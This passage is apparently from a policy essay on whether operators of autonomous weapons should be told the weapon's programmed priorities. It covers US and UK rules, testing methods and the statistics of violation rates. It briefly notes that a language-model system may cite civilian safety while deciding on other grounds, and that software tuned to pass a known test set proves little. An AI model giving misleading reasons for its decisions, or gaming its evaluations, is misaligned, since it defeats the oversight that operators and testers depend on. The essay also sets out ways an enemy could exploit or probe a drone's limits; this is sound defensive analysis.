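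Some statements about a weapon's behavior describe a force's orders, which the software does not enforce. A drone that "never fires without approval" may be technically able to fire without it, with only doctrine preventing it. Commanders can change such a limit within hours.

Systems built on language models pose a further problem, because their written reasoning can differ from how they reach a decision. A model might cite civilian safety as the reason for a choice that was based on something else.

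### What the rules require

The January 2023 text of the US directive does not require anyone to tell operators a weapon's priorities. CSIS notes that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

Several of the directive's requirements could indirectly lead to disclosure. Besides the interface rules described at the start, the directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have trained in a weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how the weapon's autonomy functions and what its limits are. A good instructor would probably cover priorities in this training, but an instructor could also meet the requirement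 by teaching only what each control does and at what range the drone can recognise a tank.

The directive does set one priority itself. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator. A weapon that complies therefore stays within those limits even if that means not hitting the target. An operator could know this priority without a display, but not how well a particular weapon follows it.

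Before formal development begins, three senior officials must verify that a weapon's design and planned use, including its "target selection and engagement logic", account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. The checks required before fielding include realistic testing, operator training and a legal review, but they do not repeat this one. The officials therefore examine the logic while the weapon is still largely a plan, and nothing requires them to tell its future operators what they learn.

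Many weapons do not need this senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are operator-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against a sudden or overwhelming attack by engaging objects such as incoming missiles. Aegis and Patriot would probably qualify for the second exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The rules on updates leave a similar gap. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones, to the point that the original approval no longer covers it. Lowering the weight the drone gives to civilian harm from 5 to 2 changes only one number but could change hundreds of decisions, and the directive doesn't say how to tell whether such a change is substantial. Testers must also check that updates have not degraded critical safety features, but that check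 clearly covers the weight only if engineers regard it as a safety feature rather than a mission setting.

Congress may add to these requirements. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of target-selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The records would help an investigator compare a stated priority with what the weapon did, but operators would benefit only if someone turned them into a briefing or a display before the next mission.

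British policy uses broader language. Joint Service Publication 936, the defence ministry's directive on dependable AI, sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of national positions on The Cove, an Australian Army website. The wider British framework refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under its principles, relevant people should also have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, which resembles the American training requirement. None of these phrases explicitly requires anyone to know which of two conflicting considerations a weapon puts first, though a commander could reasonably argue that nobody can oversee the weapon appropriately without knowing this.

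States at the UN talks on autonomous weapons are debating similar wording. The Cove reports that 42 of them issued a joint statement in September 2025 in favour of "meaningful human control". Australia did not join. The phrase could support a strong case for disclosure, since control is hardly meaningful if nobody can foresee the weapon's choices. But it could equally describe an operator who can stop the weapon without knowing its priorities.

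### What the testing guidance offers

Operators depend heavily on testers, because an operator who launches a drone and leaves it to make its own decisions cannot correct a badly written priority during the flight. According to the Pentagon's guidebook, when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

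The guidebook covers systems that act in the physical world, so testers could use it for a drone. It excludes software that only aids decisions, such as Maven and the triage advisers whose study produced much of the evidence on priorities and trust.

One of its recommended tools, the assurance case, suits a stated priority well. An assurance case is a structured argument that breaks a claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the drone, the main claim would be that it abandons strikes that endanger civilians. The smaller claims would be that the drone detects people, estimates the risk to them accurately, and applies the limit, and that the latest update has not changed any of this. A reviewer could then see, for example, that the manufacturer has plenty of evidence that the drone applies the limit but almost none that it detects people at night.

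The guidebook also recommends cognitive instrumentation, which records what goes on inside the decision software during a test. Without it, testers who see a drone strike near a bystander cannot tell whether the drone failed to detect the person or detected them and struck anyway. Another recommended method is runtime assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the complicated software. The monitor could block any proposed strike above the civilian-risk limit. Testers can check a short rule far more thoroughly than a neural network, so this is probably the most convincing way to enforce a stated limit. However, the monitor needs an estimate of the risk, and if that estimate comes from the same camera the decision software uses, the monitor will miss the same people.

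The guidebook states that the Pentagon's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Test teams can count how often a drone breaks its rule, but they have no settled method for determining whether an operator who knows that rule supervises the drone better. Trust questionnaires cannot determine this either.

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, works on this problem. Its April 2025 guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons covers both the reliability of weapons that use machine learning and their operators' trust in them, which have to be compared to tell whether that trust is calibrated.

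Testing also takes time and staff, and both may be getting scarcer. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if its new directive shortened testing or sped up fielding. The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office ensure that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. The Arms Control Association points out that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

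### A test of one stated priority

Testers could check the drone's statement about civilians directly. They would first have to make it precise, for example by replacing "may be in the blast area" with "have a more than 5 percent chance of being in the blast area". They would then build scenarios in which the two priorities conflict, with a valuable target about to escape and people close enough for the risk to exceed the limit. An empty road or a worthless target in a crowd would not test the statement, because the priorities don't conflict in those cases. Every strike above the limit would count as a violation.

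A drone that never fired would pass this test. In the directive's glossary, minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Testers therefore also need matching scenarios with nobody nearby, in which they count how often the drone gives up a strike for no reason.

Suppose the drone commits no violations in 300 conflict scenarios. If its true violation rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when

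*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is about 1 percent. A quick approximation for a clean record is 3 divided by the number of trials. The table gives the bound for other results.

| Independent conflict trials | Violations | 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
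| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Only the conflict scenarios count towards these totals. If a manufacturer reports 300 flawless missions but the priorities conflicted in 30 of them, the bound for conflicts is 9.5 percent.

Independent scenarios are difficult to create. Testers might produce 300 scenarios by taking ten streets and varying the time of day and the target in each. If the drone's mistakes depend mostly on the street, because of its awnings or shadows, the test resembles ten trials more than 300, and the bound could be as high as 26 percent. Testers should also keep the scenarios secret from the manufacturer. If engineers adjust the software until it passes a known set, the result shows little about how the drone would perform in other scenarios.

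The number of scenarios grows quickly with the number of priorities. Five priorities make ten pairs, so testing each pair in 300 conflicts would take 3,000 scenarios. An update that might affect every pair would require another 3,000. Only simulation can provide that many. Testers could then repeat a sample with a real, unarmed drone over a mock village, mainly to check whether it behaves as it did in simulation.

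### Which failure rate to show

Testers can run each scenario twice, once giving the decision software the true positions of everyone in the street and once making it rely on the drone's camera. Suppose the drone commits no violations in 300 trials with the true positions but commits 24 in 300 with the camera, each time because it failed to detect people. The software follows its stated priority, but the drone as a whole violates it in 8 percent of the camera trials.

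An operator needs both results. For example, a report might state that the drone held fire in all 300 tests in which it had information that civilians were present, but failed to detect civilians in 24 of 300 camera tests. The operator would then know to look for people the drone has missed. A single figure of 8 percent would not show whether the problem lay in the drone's detection or its priorities.

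The chance that a proposed strike will endanger civilians depends on where the drone is as well as on its failure rate. Suppose the drone misses civilians in 8 percent of the cases where they are present, never detects people who are not there, and proposes a strike whenever it detects nobody. On a desert road where civilians are close to the target 10 percent of the time, it misses them in 0.8 percent of all cases and correctly finds the road empty in 90 percent, so fewer than one in a hundred of its proposed strikes would endanger anyone. In a market where civilians are present 80 percent of the time, it misses them in 6.4 percent of all cases and correctly finds nobody in 20 percent, so about 24 percent of its proposed strikes would endanger civilians. The drone's priority, software and failure rate are the same in both places, so a display that gave only the failure rate would leave operators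 much too confident about strikes in the market.

The test result should therefore probably limit where a force may use the drone, as well as appear on its screen. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, proposes four pillars for the use of lethal autonomous weapons: certification, authority, restriction and accountability. Under this scheme, testers might certify the drone for open desert, and commanders would keep it out of markets until it had passed tests there too. That would protect people even if the operator misread the display. Cadets' response to an adviser described as "extensively tested" suggests that some operators would misread it.

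The display should also give the software version and the test conditions. A clean record with an earlier version is some evidence, but how much depends on what the update changed. Records of failures in service would help keep the figures current. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses, such as an operator stopping a strike at the last moment, are particularly useful because they can reveal a violation before anyone dies.

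### Telling operators without telling the enemy

Disclosure could help an enemy exploit the weapon. If a drone abandons strikes when civilians are close, an enemy crew can park its vehicle beside a clinic. Knowing the exact limit helps the crew even more, because if it knows the limit is 5 percent, it can estimate how many bystanders are enough to prevent a strike.

Armed forces could teach operators a weapon's priorities without making them public, as they routinely do with detailed rules of engagement. Disclosing the general priority would reveal little to an enemy anyway, because the laws of war already forbid excessive harm to civilians, and enemies can decide to hide among civilians without knowing how a weapon is programmed.

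Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through review under the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the policy. This silence protects whatever the reviewers learned about each weapon's logic, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a stated priority. Operators therefore have to rely on the government's internal testing being thorough and honest.

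Secrecy is harder to keep as more people use a weapon. A navy can brief a few hundred Aegis operators, but an army that issues small drones to every platoon should expect the enemy to capture some of the screens and soldiers. The army could show the general order of priorities on the display and teach the exact limits only in classified training. Operators would then have to remember the figures that matter most in close cases, which is hard when they are tired.

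An enemy can also learn a weapon's priorities by watching it. In the earlier example, the drone's decisions in two well-chosen cases showed that its weight on civilian harm was between 3 and 3.75. An enemy could stage such cases with decoy vehicles and a few mannequins. Withholding the weight from operators would then deprive them of information the enemy could get anyway.

Testers can measure how much an enemy would gain from knowing a drone's priorities. The directive already requires tests against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures, and the guidebook recommends adversarial testing. Two teams could try to stop lawful strikes or provoke unlawful ones, with only one team given the drone's priorities. If the informed team did hardly any better, there would be little reason to keep the priorities from operators.

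Such a test would also correct a weakness in the 1 percent figure, which holds only if the conflicts in battle resemble the ones in the test. An enemy chooses situations deliberately. If the drone always overlooks people under green awnings, and these appear in one test scenario in 500, the drone has a better than even chance of completing 300 trials without a violation. An enemy who discovered the flaw and wanted to provoke a massacre could put up green awnings in every street.

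Pilots who fly near an autonomous weapon, including allied pilots, may need to know what it treats as a threat, even if they never operate it. The crew of the British Tornado had as much reason as the Patriot operators to know how broadly the Patriot's computer defined a missile.
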